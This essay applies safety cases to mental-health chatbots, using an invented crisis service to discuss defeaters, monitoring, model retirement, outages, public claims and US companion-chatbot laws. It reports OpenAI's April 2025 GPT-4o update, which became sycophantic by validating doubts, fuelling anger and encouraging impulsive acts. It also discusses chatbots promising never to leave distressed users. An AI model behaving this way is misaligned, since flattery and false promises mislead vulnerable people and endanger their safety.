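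The log for the handover subclaim records when a counsellor sends a first message. A counsellor with three users waiting could write "I'm here" to each of them within the hour and then talk to only one. Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful" to expose such gaps. Here the assurance case needs to justify the step from the measured claim, "a counsellor sent a message within 60 minutes", to the useful one, "a person able to help took up the case".

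The four subclaims cover only the period until a counsellor answers. Suppose the chatbot stops replying once a counsellor joins, and the counsellor's shift ends twenty minutes later. The software's designers assumed that the counsellor would stay, while the counsellor assumed that the chatbot would take over again. The user is left alone even though all four subclaims are true. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, warns of the same problem in machines, where parts that work individually can fail together because their assumptions are incompatible.

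### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Engineers have always looked for flaws in their own arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often do so implicitly, so a later reader can't tell which doubts they considered. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, records those doubts in the case itself. Its founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that traditional cases had worked well for conventional systems but poorly for machine learning.

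*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the procedure. Anyone who suspects a weakness in part of the diagram attaches a doubt to it, which can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". That part then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. Someone must then either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a defeater and investigate it, recording the reasoning in a small case of its own.

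If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too. If it refutes the defeater, the claim regains its support, and the record stays in the file for anyone who later raises the same concern. Developers can also accept a flaw as a residual doubt, provided they judge it insignificant and explain why.

In the invented case, clinicians can check for empty greetings by reading 300 random handovers. If they find a real conversation in every one, empty greetings occur in at most about 1% of handovers, and the operator can reasonably accept that as a residual doubt. The gap after the counsellor leaves is real, so the operator changes the software so that the chatbot resumes, and adds a fifth subclaim with its own evidence. The consent problem is harder, because the operator can't read the conversations of people who have refused permission.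 It is also too significant to ignore, so the operator has to narrow the top claim again, to users who agreed to a review.

Dismissing a defeater is the easiest part of this procedure to abuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how much damage the defeater could do. Another reviewer can then check the decision, or reopen it if an assumption changes. The card for the empty greetings would record that clinicians chose the 300 handovers at random and included the night shift.

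Some engineers go further and use eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. This makes them look for problems, but it works only if their list of reasons is complete. A team that never considered what happens when a counsellor's shift ends could refute every reason on its list and still wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

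### Judging confidence in the whole

Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard called indefeasibility. Assessors must be confident that no remaining doubt or credible new information would change the decision. To approach this standard, Bloomfield and Rushby check the logic, estimate probabilities, explore defeaters and weigh the residual risks.

The first check is the logical one, which tests whether each set of subclaims is enough to establish the claim above it. A side-claim explains why the set is complete. For the invented service, the side-claim would be that a crisis case can go wrong only through recognition, answer, handover or availability. This is false, because a case can also go wrong when the counsellor's shift ends.

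Assessors then ask how strongly each piece of evidence separates the claim from its alternatives. One measure comes from the statistician I. J. Good and the codebreakers of the Second World War:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the claim is that the classifier misses 2% of crisis cases, and the alternative is 5%. A clean result on 20 scripted messages is only 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true as if the alternative is, which gives a weight of evidence of 0.27 (the base-10 logarithm of that ratio). Six misses in 300 real cases is about 38 times as likely under the claim, for a weight of 1.6. The scripted test hardly distinguishes the two rates, even though its clean result would look reassuring in a report.

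Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the earlier evidence. Another success on similar test scripts would be unsurprising even if the claim were false, so a review of real conversations adds more.

Combining confidence in the subclaims into one number can make a case look stronger when part of it is removed. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four subclaims, multiplying gives 81% for the whole case, and adding up the doubts gives 80%. If the operator deletes the handover subclaim, which depends on people, the results rise to 86% and 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this effect themselves, and they answer that the shortened argument would fail the logical check because the remaining subclaims no longer establish the top claim.

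Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that all could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods were meant to test the logic and measure confidence at the same time. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own two formulas for general use. Their replacement, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), takes account of how independent and diverse the subclaims are.

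The numbers are most useful for comparing parts of a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims. The invented operator could use the numbers to decide whether to spend its next thousand hours reading conversations or checking handovers, but it shouldn't tell the public that it is "81% confident" in its safety.

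### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). Its summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which was missed. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. In a speech to the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said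 that a large amount of paperwork declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks.

A chatbot company could easily make the same mistake. If its staff believe that the product must be safe because a million people use it every week, they will write the assurance case to confirm that belief and spend little time looking for crises that the chatbot missed.

The review proposed keeping safety cases but improving them. It suggested calling them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Writing the case in-house matters particularly for a crisis service, because an outside consultant may not know that counsellors greet three people at once when the night shift is short-staffed.

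Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, made a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking or explaining away evidence that it isn't. She thought safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 largely accepts her point, since it tells developers to generate doubts deliberately to guard against this bias. But developers may choose doubts that are easy to answer, so an outside reviewer with time and a reason to find faults would be a stronger safeguard.

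Leveson also criticised the lack of evidence that safety cases work. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson agrees that evidence is lacking and finds most of her conclusions sensible, but thinks she gives too much space to Nimrod and too little to researchers who have reported benefits. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. In a review of safety cases across industries, Sujan (2016) also reports criticism that they encourage box-ticking, and cites studies that found little evidence of their value to regulators.

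Engineers' confidence can't substitute for evidence that assurance cases work, because the people who wrote the Nimrod case were confident too. Researchers could plant known flaws in several cases and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The result would show whether the search helps reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether assurance cases save lives. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to use assurance cases to organise measurements, but not to replace them.

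### Safety cases in English health software

England's health service already uses safety cases for software, under two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use, such as a hospital. The manufacturer and the organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management.

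A hazard log starts from what could go wrong, which partly answers Leveson. For each hazard, it records the possible causes, the harm to patients, the controls, and the risk that remains. In the invented service, one hazard would be that a user agrees to speak to a counsellor and nobody answers. The causes might include a lost alert or an unstaffed shift, and the controls would include the second alert after ten minutes.

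This division of work suits a safety function that depends on people. If a hospital bought the invented service and staffed it with its own nurses, the manufacturer would have to show that alerts arrive, and the hospital would have to show that someone answers them. Each could write a sound case while assuming that the other was responsible for what happens at the end of a shift, so a reviewer should read both cases together.

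The standards predate today's generative AI and don't set an acceptable miss rate for a crisis classifier. NHS England still applied both to generative AI in its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into clinical notes. The standards don't cover a general consumer chatbot that no health or care organisation has adopted, even if its users regularly discuss suicide with it.

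### Which arguments suit a limit that depends on people

Interest in safety cases for AI has grown quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies from before September 2025 and found that the number of studies rose sharply from 2024. The typical case makes a conditional claim and supports it with tests. Lee and colleagues also offer templates that combine types of claim, argument and evidence. Some of these templates suit a crisis service much better than others.

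A threshold-based argument shows that an estimated risk is below a stated limit. This is probably the best basis for the handover subclaim, because the operator can count how often counsellors fail to answer and compare that rate with its 10% limit.

A barrier argument relies on several independent safeguards. In Lee and colleagues' example, human review backs up automated content filters in case they fail. They classify this reasoning as deductive, but when a safeguard relies on people, the conclusion depends on how often they respond and how independent they are of the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. A barrier argument for the invented service therefore needs evidence that counsellors can read the user's own words, have time to respond, and are allowed to act.

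Comparative arguments claim that a system is no worse than something else, such as the previous version. They help when nobody can define an acceptable absolute failure rate, but Lee and colleagues found that writers often don't say whether anyone had shown that the baseline was safe. A new version that abandons no more users in crisis than the old one may still abandon too many.

An argument that the model is incapable of causing harm can support a ban on dangerous information. It can't support a promise of human help, because keeping that promise requires the model to be able to bring in a counsellor. Guideline-based arguments infer safety from compliance with a recognised framework. They can show that the operator trained its staff and kept a hazard log, but relying on them alone would repeat the mistake made with Nimrod.

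Lee and colleagues also found that many cases don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and management decisions after release. This is a serious omission for a crisis service, because its case may no longer be sound once a counsellor it depends on leaves.

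## Keeping the claim true after release

The operator's evidence for the invented service comes from English text chats with version 4.2 between January and March. If the operator replaces the model in April, clinicians' scores for the old replies are not direct evidence about the new ones. The counsellors may still respond as quickly, since their rota is the same, but a model that recommends them more warmly could send them more users than they can answer.

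### Which evidence a change invalidates

A new model can be better at one part of the job and worse at another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran the same 14 scripted conversations five times on each of three OpenAI models and scored the 2,100 replies out of ten. Crisis recognition rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 8.93 for o4-mini and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Advice safety, which includes leaving medical questions to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.39 and then 9.28. Empathy hardly changed. An operator who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini and retested only crisis recognition would miss the decline in advice safety.

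An average score can also hide a model's worst turns. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognition but scored 3.6 on the second and third turns. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. A model grader from the first author's company produced these scores, and Keeman and Keeman had not yet compared them with clinicians' ratings. They also tested the models with their own short system prompt, so the results don't directly describe ChatGPT.

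Changes other than a new model can invalidate evidence too.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The same model can behave very differently, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with and without one | Clinicians' scores for whole conversations |
| Memory | Earlier chats can affect how the model interprets and answers a message | Conversations that continue over several days |
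| Voice mode | The classifier may get a faulty transcript and no tone of voice | Recognition from real speech, and whether users notice a helpline on the screen |
| New language | The classifier, the model, the helpline list and the counsellors all have to work in it | Every part of the assurance case |

Testers may not know which model a user will get. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A test of the chosen model could therefore miss the one that answers in a crisis.

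Companies that license a model can also lose access to the version they tested. Under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", OpenAI offered developers the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was running, then removed it in February 2026. According to Wu, OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of that version, so developers who had tested it could not repeat their tests or go back to it. The operator of the invented service should license a fixed, dated version and find out how long it will stay available.

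### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could harm users' mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the failure happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

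Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process already included questions about suicide, so passing such questions doesn't show that a model is safe for someone in distress.

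OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was a quick response, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the invented service, a five-day fault would affect about 1,070 crisis cases.

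Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm, but it reveals only the problems that someone measures. OpenAI tested an update this way and measured whether users were pleased. Suppose the invented service gives a new version to 5% of its users for a week, and clinicians read the conversations of the 75 or so who are in crisis. They would expect about two bad conversations at the old failure rate of 3%, and about seven if the rate had tripled. Finding seven would be a good reason to stop the release, but finding only two wouldn't prove that the new version was as safe as the old one.

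### Outages

An outage can leave a user in crisis without a reply, a helpline or a counsellor, however good the model is. An availability of 99.9% allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year. If the invented service's 78,000 crisis cases a year were spread evenly, about 78 would begin while the service was down. Version 4.2 failed 0.5% of its availability checks. Over a full year, that rate would mean about 44 hours of downtime, with about 390 cases beginning during it.

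These totals leave out conversations that an outage interrupts. If a crisis conversation lasts half an hour (an invented figure), four or five are under way at any moment. With the same 99.9% availability, one outage of 8.8 hours would cut off four or five conversations, while 100 outages of about five minutes each would cut off roughly 450. Some users would wait out a five-minute gap, but others might take the silence as rejection.

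An outage began late on 9 June 2025, when a routine update disconnected many of the servers that run ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the share of errors peaked at about 35% during the worst six hours, and that full recovery took more than 15 hours. Its engineers got alerts immediately but had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers, which prolonged the outage. If each message failed independently at a 35% rate, only about 1 in 75 ten-message conversations would get through without an error.

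During the outage, some users saw the message "Too many concurrent requests", while a reporter for Tom's Guide (2025) didn't get even that. Neither gave a person in distress a route to help. Users could still contact a helpline, since helplines don't run on OpenAI's servers, but only if they thought of it and knew how. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's 10-hour outage has given me a new perspective on AI* describes readers who spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT, and others who used it to make sense of their thoughts or get to sleep. These readers chose to write in, so their emails can't show how many people in crisis the outage affected.

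### Fallbacks that don't need the model

The simplest fallback is a static page of helpline numbers on another company's servers. It needs no model or database, and it shouldn't need a login. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration change on 2 June 2026 disrupted login and conversations for some ChatGPT users for over two hours. A helpline page behind the login could have failed along with the chatbot. The invented service's app also stores the numbers on the user's phone and shows them with every error message. Stored numbers go out of date, so the app has to refresh them.

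A static page can't do everything the service normally does. If people used the page as often as the first Koko trial suggests, and helplines answered 90% of them, between 11 and 28 of the 78 users would reach a counsellor. That is much better than an error message, but at least 50 people would still not reach a counsellor.

Helplines have outages too. On 1 December 2022, a cyberattack stopped calls to America's 988 helpline for nearly a day, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Callers heard a message about an outage, but text and chat still worked. North Carolina's health department announced that calls were going to backup centers, so callers might speak to a counsellor in another state (NCDHHS, *988 Crisis and Suicide Lifeline Phone Service Restored*, 2022). A fallback page should therefore list several routes that are unlikely to fail together, such as a number to call and another to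 text.

People also need to hear about the alternatives during an outage. The FCC (2023), which regulates American telecoms, adopted rules requiring companies that carry 988 calls to report outages, partly so that officials could tell the public how else to get help. The rules cover outages that last at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, which for a one-hour outage means 15,000 users. In January 2024 the reporting requirement was still awaiting federal approval, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes 988 Outage Reporting R&O in Fed. Reg* (2024). The invented service gets about nine new crisis cases an hour, so it needs a much lower threshold for warning its users.

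### Closing a service or retiring a model

Closing a service affects users like a permanent outage, except that the company can prepare them for it. Woebot was a mental-health chatbot for people such as those waiting to see a psychologist, according to New Atlas. By late April 2025, its maker had emailed users that the app would close on 30 June. They could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Two months is a reasonable time to look for other support, and a therapist might find the logs useful, but downloading them doesn't connect users with other care.

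Shutting down a service may be the responsible choice. Yara AI closed its mental-health chatbot in 2025, and its co-founder Joe Braidwood explained that AI becomes dangerous when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). People who relied on such a service still need somewhere else to go.

When a company retires only a model, users keep the service but lose the version they knew. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o twice. In August 2025 it removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users who objected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT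 models* (2026).

The January announcement offered newer models with friendlier styles and controls for warmth. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and acknowledged that losing it would frustrate some of them. The announcement offered no referral or support for people who depended on the model emotionally. GPT-5.1, one of the two models that OpenAI said addressed users' complaints, stayed in ChatGPT only 26 days longer than GPT-4o.

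Studies of these removals describe distress, but they can't establish how common it was. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had cried all morning and asked for the old model back. Users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) described losing carefully built working routines without warning. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that people also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the change reasonably. Because they were selected by that hashtag, the posts overrepresent people who objected.

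None of these studies measured whether losing GPT-4o put anyone at greater risk of suicide. The scores from Keeman and Keeman suggest that people who moved to a newer model may have got one that recognised a crisis sooner. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o instead. Those versions may lack ChatGPT's system prompt and crisis classifiers, so retiring a model could leave its most attached users with fewer safeguards.

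### A clinician's duty not to abandon a patient

Doctors and psychologists already distinguish ending care from abandoning a patient. They have no duty to treat someone forever and don't need the patient's permission to stop. Barnett and Coffman (2015) explain in *Termination and Abandonment* that a psychotherapist abandons a client by ending treatment without a proper process. A therapist can also abandon a client during treatment by being unreachable in a crisis or failing to arrange cover for an absence.

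According to the American Medical Association's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022), physicians should warn patients at the outset about anything likely to interrupt their care. Before withdrawing, they must give patients enough notice to find another physician and help with the transfer where appropriate. Psychologists have similar rules, although they may stop treatment abruptly if a client threatens them.

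In *Time to Say Goodbye* (2025), the ethics committee of the American Board of Professional Psychology advises psychologists to leave a "professional will" that sets out who will contact their clients and take over their care if the psychologist falls ill or dies. Because the therapists whom psychologists recommend may have waiting lists, they can also suggest self-help groups. The committee also cites a principle that psychologists should avoid "unwise or unclear commitments". I think "we will never abandon you" is a good example of one.

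These rules don't bind a software company, but most of them translate easily.

| Clinician's duty | Equivalent for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Warn clients at the start | Tell new users that the service can go down, change or close |
| Arrange cover | Keep the fallback page running and counsellors on call |
| Give notice | Announce a closure at least two months ahead, by email and in the app |
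| Refer and hand over | Suggest other services, and offer a summary that the user can give to a new helper |
| Leave a professional will | Set aside money to keep the helpline page online if the company fails |

The comparison is weaker when a company retires a model but keeps the service open. This is more like a clinic replacing a therapist, where patients still have someone to see but need notice and an introduction. A company is also less able to do this than a clinician, who knows each patient and can phone those most at risk. The invented service can at least delay the change for users who recently had a crisis and ask a counsellor to offer them a conversation first.

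### A monitoring plan

After release, the operator needs to notice when its claim stops being true. All the figures in this plan are invented.

| Measure | What triggers action | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases among 1,000 unflagged users a week | 10 in four weeks | More misses may mean more people in crisis, with the same miss rate |
| Number of flags | A change of 5% from one week to the next | Fewer flags may mean less distress or worse detection |
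| The same test conversations every week | The classifier misses one that it used to catch | Developers may tune the classifier to these conversations |
| Reports from users and helplines | One credible report of a dangerous reply or an unanswered user | Most people whom the service fails never complain |
| Counsellors' response times | 50 of the week's 500 or so accepted offers wait over an hour | A quick greeting counts as an answer, and a good week can hide a bad night |
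| Surprise drills through the whole product | One test case gets no answer | Counsellors may recognise a drill |
| Availability checks every minute | Ten minutes of errors, or any failure of the fallback page | A page may load while logins or replies fail |

The first measure needs careful design. If the classifier misses 2% of crisis cases, it misses 30 a week, scattered among nearly 989,000 unflagged users. Reviewers who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users from this group each week would find a missed case about once every 33 weeks.

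The operator can improve the odds of detecting a rise in missed cases by adding a second, more sensitive screen, much as the audit of Ash used a model grader. Suppose the screen picks out 2% of unflagged users and catches 80% of the cases the classifier missed. Reviewers who sample 1,000 users a week from this group would find about five missed cases in four weeks, or about 15 if the classifier's miss rate tripled. An alarm threshold of ten cases in four weeks would detect the tripling 91% of the time, with a false alarm about once every three years. At two minutes per user, the reviews would take 33 hours a week. Reviewers should also sample some of the remaining users for cases the screen missed.

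Flags take much less work to count but are hard to interpret, because most are false alarms. If the classifier went from missing 2% of crisis cases to missing half of them, the weekly total would fall only from about 11,460 to 10,740, or 6%. A holiday could have the same effect. If the classifier also starts missing test conversations that it used to catch, worse detection is the more likely explanation. If it still catches them all, distress may have fallen, or users may be expressing it in ways the test conversations don't include.

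The operator starts investigating any trigger the same day. If it has recently changed something, it first restores the previous version, then looks for the cause. Clinicians can also halt a release if the replies seem wrong to them, even if every metric looks good. That authority might have stopped OpenAI's April update.

The operator narrows the claim if the problem affects only one group or if it has no evidence for that group. For example, when it adds a voice mode, it claims nothing about voice until clinicians have reviewed enough spoken conversations. The operator withdraws the claim if a new review doesn't support the 85% figure or if nobody can explain a trigger within two weeks.

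Withdrawing a claim doesn't protect anyone from a faulty chatbot, so the operator also has to decide when to switch the chatbot off. Suppose an update makes 5% of crisis replies dangerous and the operator can't restore the previous version. Leaving the chatbot on would expose about 11 people a day to a dangerous reply. Switching it off would leave all 214 people who use it in a crisis that day with only the fallback page and whatever help the counsellors could give. I would switch it off if the dangerous replies encouraged suicide, but probably not if they only gave the wrong opening hours for a helpline. The operator should write down which faults justify switching it off and who can make that decision overnight.

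## What may be claimed in public and what the law requires

An operator that narrows or withdraws its internal claim also has to correct its website, adverts and in-app messages, because users never see the assurance case. If the product page still reads "we never abandon a user in crisis", users have only that sentence to rely on.

### Wording the claim

The operator of the invented service can draft a public claim by answering six questions:

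1. What did someone measure? Showing a helpline and getting an answer from a counsellor are different results.
2. Which version, users and dates does the measurement cover?
3. Who did the measuring, and do they work for the company?
4. How many failures were there, and out of how many cases?
5. What has nobody tested?
6. What should users do if the service fails them?

These are the results for three states of evidence, with invented figures.

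| Evidence | What the operator could publish |
|---|---|
| None | "We built this chatbot to show you a helpline if you tell it you are thinking about suicide. We have not measured how often it does, and it may misunderstand you. If you need a person now, use the number at the top of this page." |
| Tests before release | "Before we released version 4.2, our own clinicians scored 1,000 scripted conversations in English with adults in crisis. The chatbot fell short of our written standard in 50. We do not yet know how it does with real users, or how long they wait for a counsellor. If you need a person now, use the number at the top of this page." |
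| Data from real use | "From January to March, our own clinicians found 300 conversations in which UK adults told version 4.2, in English, that they were thinking about suicide. The software missed 6 and replied poorly in 9. Of 3,000 people who accepted a counsellor, 210 waited over an hour. We read only the chats of people who agreed to it, and have not tested the service for teenagers or people who only hint. If you need a person now, use the number at the top of this page." |

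The first version is honest only if engineers have built the feature. If they haven't, the operator should publish the helpline number without making any claims.

The third version omits the assurance case's 85% figure because readers would need to know what "as specified" means. The raw counts are easier to understand but make the result look more certain than it is, so the operator should link to a page giving the upper limits on the failure rates.

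Before publishing a safety claim, the operator can show it to people outside the company and ask what they would expect to happen if they wrote to the chatbot in despair at three in the morning. If many of them expect a person to reply and the service only shows a phone number, the claim is misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate.

"Always here for you" fails that test for a different reason. An outage makes it false, and no company can promise to exist forever. Admitting this won't necessarily drive people away. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with recent mental-health problems ranked honesty above warmth in a chatbot, although it did not test the wording of product pages.

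The chatbot can also make promises that its operator would never publish. If it writes "I will never leave you" to a desperate user, that is a public claim even though the conversation is private, so clinicians should count such replies as failures. Two new state laws, described below, restrict related behaviour with minors. Washington's covers output designed to promote exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and California's covers encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support at all.

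### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, set out this rule in a 1984 policy statement. If the invented operator advertised in January without such a basis, it would have broken the rule even if tests finished in March supported the claim.

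The amount of evidence a claim needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. False reassurance in a suicidal crisis can lead to a death, which points to a high standard. An advert that mentions a particular level of proof, such as "clinically tested", needs at least that level of proof.

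The FTC also considers what reasonable consumers take an advert to mean, including what it only implies. If they read "never abandon" as a description of what the service does, the company needs evidence that the description is true, even if it intended the phrase as a wish or a design rule. Vague praise such as "we care" usually doesn't need evidence because nobody can test it.

In July 2024, the FTC applied these principles to AI moderation in a case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged, among other things, that NGL had falsely claimed its AI filtered out cyberbullying and other harmful messages. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. Because NGL settled, no court decided how well the filter worked or how much evidence NGL needed to support its claim. The case shows that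 regulators can treat a claim about a safety filter like any other product claim.

The rule has a large gap because a company that makes no advertising claims about crises has nothing to substantiate. Any requirement to disclose has to come from other laws.

### Protocols, reports and results

A law can require a company to have a crisis protocol, to report on it, or to achieve a result. Recent American laws on companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user, mostly require a protocol and some reporting.

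| Law | Have a protocol | Report on it | Achieve a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes, including a referral to crisis services | Publish details; report the number of referral notices each year from July 2027 | No permitted failure rate |
| New York's companion law | Yes, with "reasonable efforts" to detect and address risk | Not in its crisis provision | No permitted failure rate |
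| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Yes, with "reasonable" methods and measures | Publish details and the yearly number of referral notices | No permitted failure rate |
| California SB 1119, children only, mostly from July 2027 | Yes, with extra steps for an imminent threat | Document test results; publish a summary of an independent audit | Reasonable mitigation of known risks, but no permitted failure rate |

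California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It is unclear whether one missed notice counts as a violation. An operator could argue that it maintained the protocol and that the classifier made a mistake. A plaintiff could answer that the protocol had to provide the notice and did not. If the plaintiff's reading prevailed, the requirement would be a duty to achieve a result. A 2% miss rate in the invented service would then mean 1,560 possible violations a year, though only people who could prove an injury could sue.

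That argument is harder to make under New York's wording. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for taking reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

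Washington's legislators weakened a duty to prevent self-harm content before passing their bill. As introduced, the bill required a protocol to "prevent the generation of content" encouraging or describing self-harm. The version that passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires "reasonable measures to prevent" it. A single harmful reply would have breached the original wording, but compliance now depends on how hard the operator tried to prevent one. The law also allows automated referrals, so a banner can satisfy it without involving any of the operator's staff.

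Neither California nor Washington requires services to report the most important number, the share of crisis cases that got no referral. Suppose the invented service shows each flagged user one notice a week. If its classifier misses 2% of crisis cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users, the service would report about 596,000 notices a year. It would report almost the same total if the classifier missed half the crisis cases but raised 7% more false alarms.

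In *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (2026), the product designer Venita Subramanian welcomes the disclosures HB 2225 requires but objects that companies need not publish their evaluation methods or failure rates. She wants rules that "expose imperfections, not describe perfect guardrails", with aggregate figures for the public and more detailed evidence for regulators and independent evaluators.

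SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but their annual report to the state may contain only the items on the statute's list, which does not include a miss rate. An operator that wanted to disclose one would have to do so elsewhere. The list does include protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that wording favours a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject, but clinicians scoring VERA-MH conversations would mark that chatbot down for failing to ask about the user's safety.

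According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the bill required more, including regular independent audits and yearly counts of how often an operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often its chatbot raised the subject. A later analysis reports that lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some of its supporters. Counting how often a chatbot raised the subject was also flawed, because a chatbot that properly asks a distressed user about suicide would have looked worse than one that never asked.

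SB 1119, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, brought back audits where children are concerned. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his death. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

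The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes closest to requiring a measured guarantee. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must document a risk assessment that summarises its test results for each kind of harm and describes its methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent, where that is safe, or give the child a streamlined way to connect to a crisis line.

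Independent auditors must then describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. The first audits are due by January 2029, and companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public gets only a high-level summary, which does not have to include a failure rate. If the invented service were open to Californian teenagers, it would therefore have to test its safeguards but would not have to publish its miss rate.

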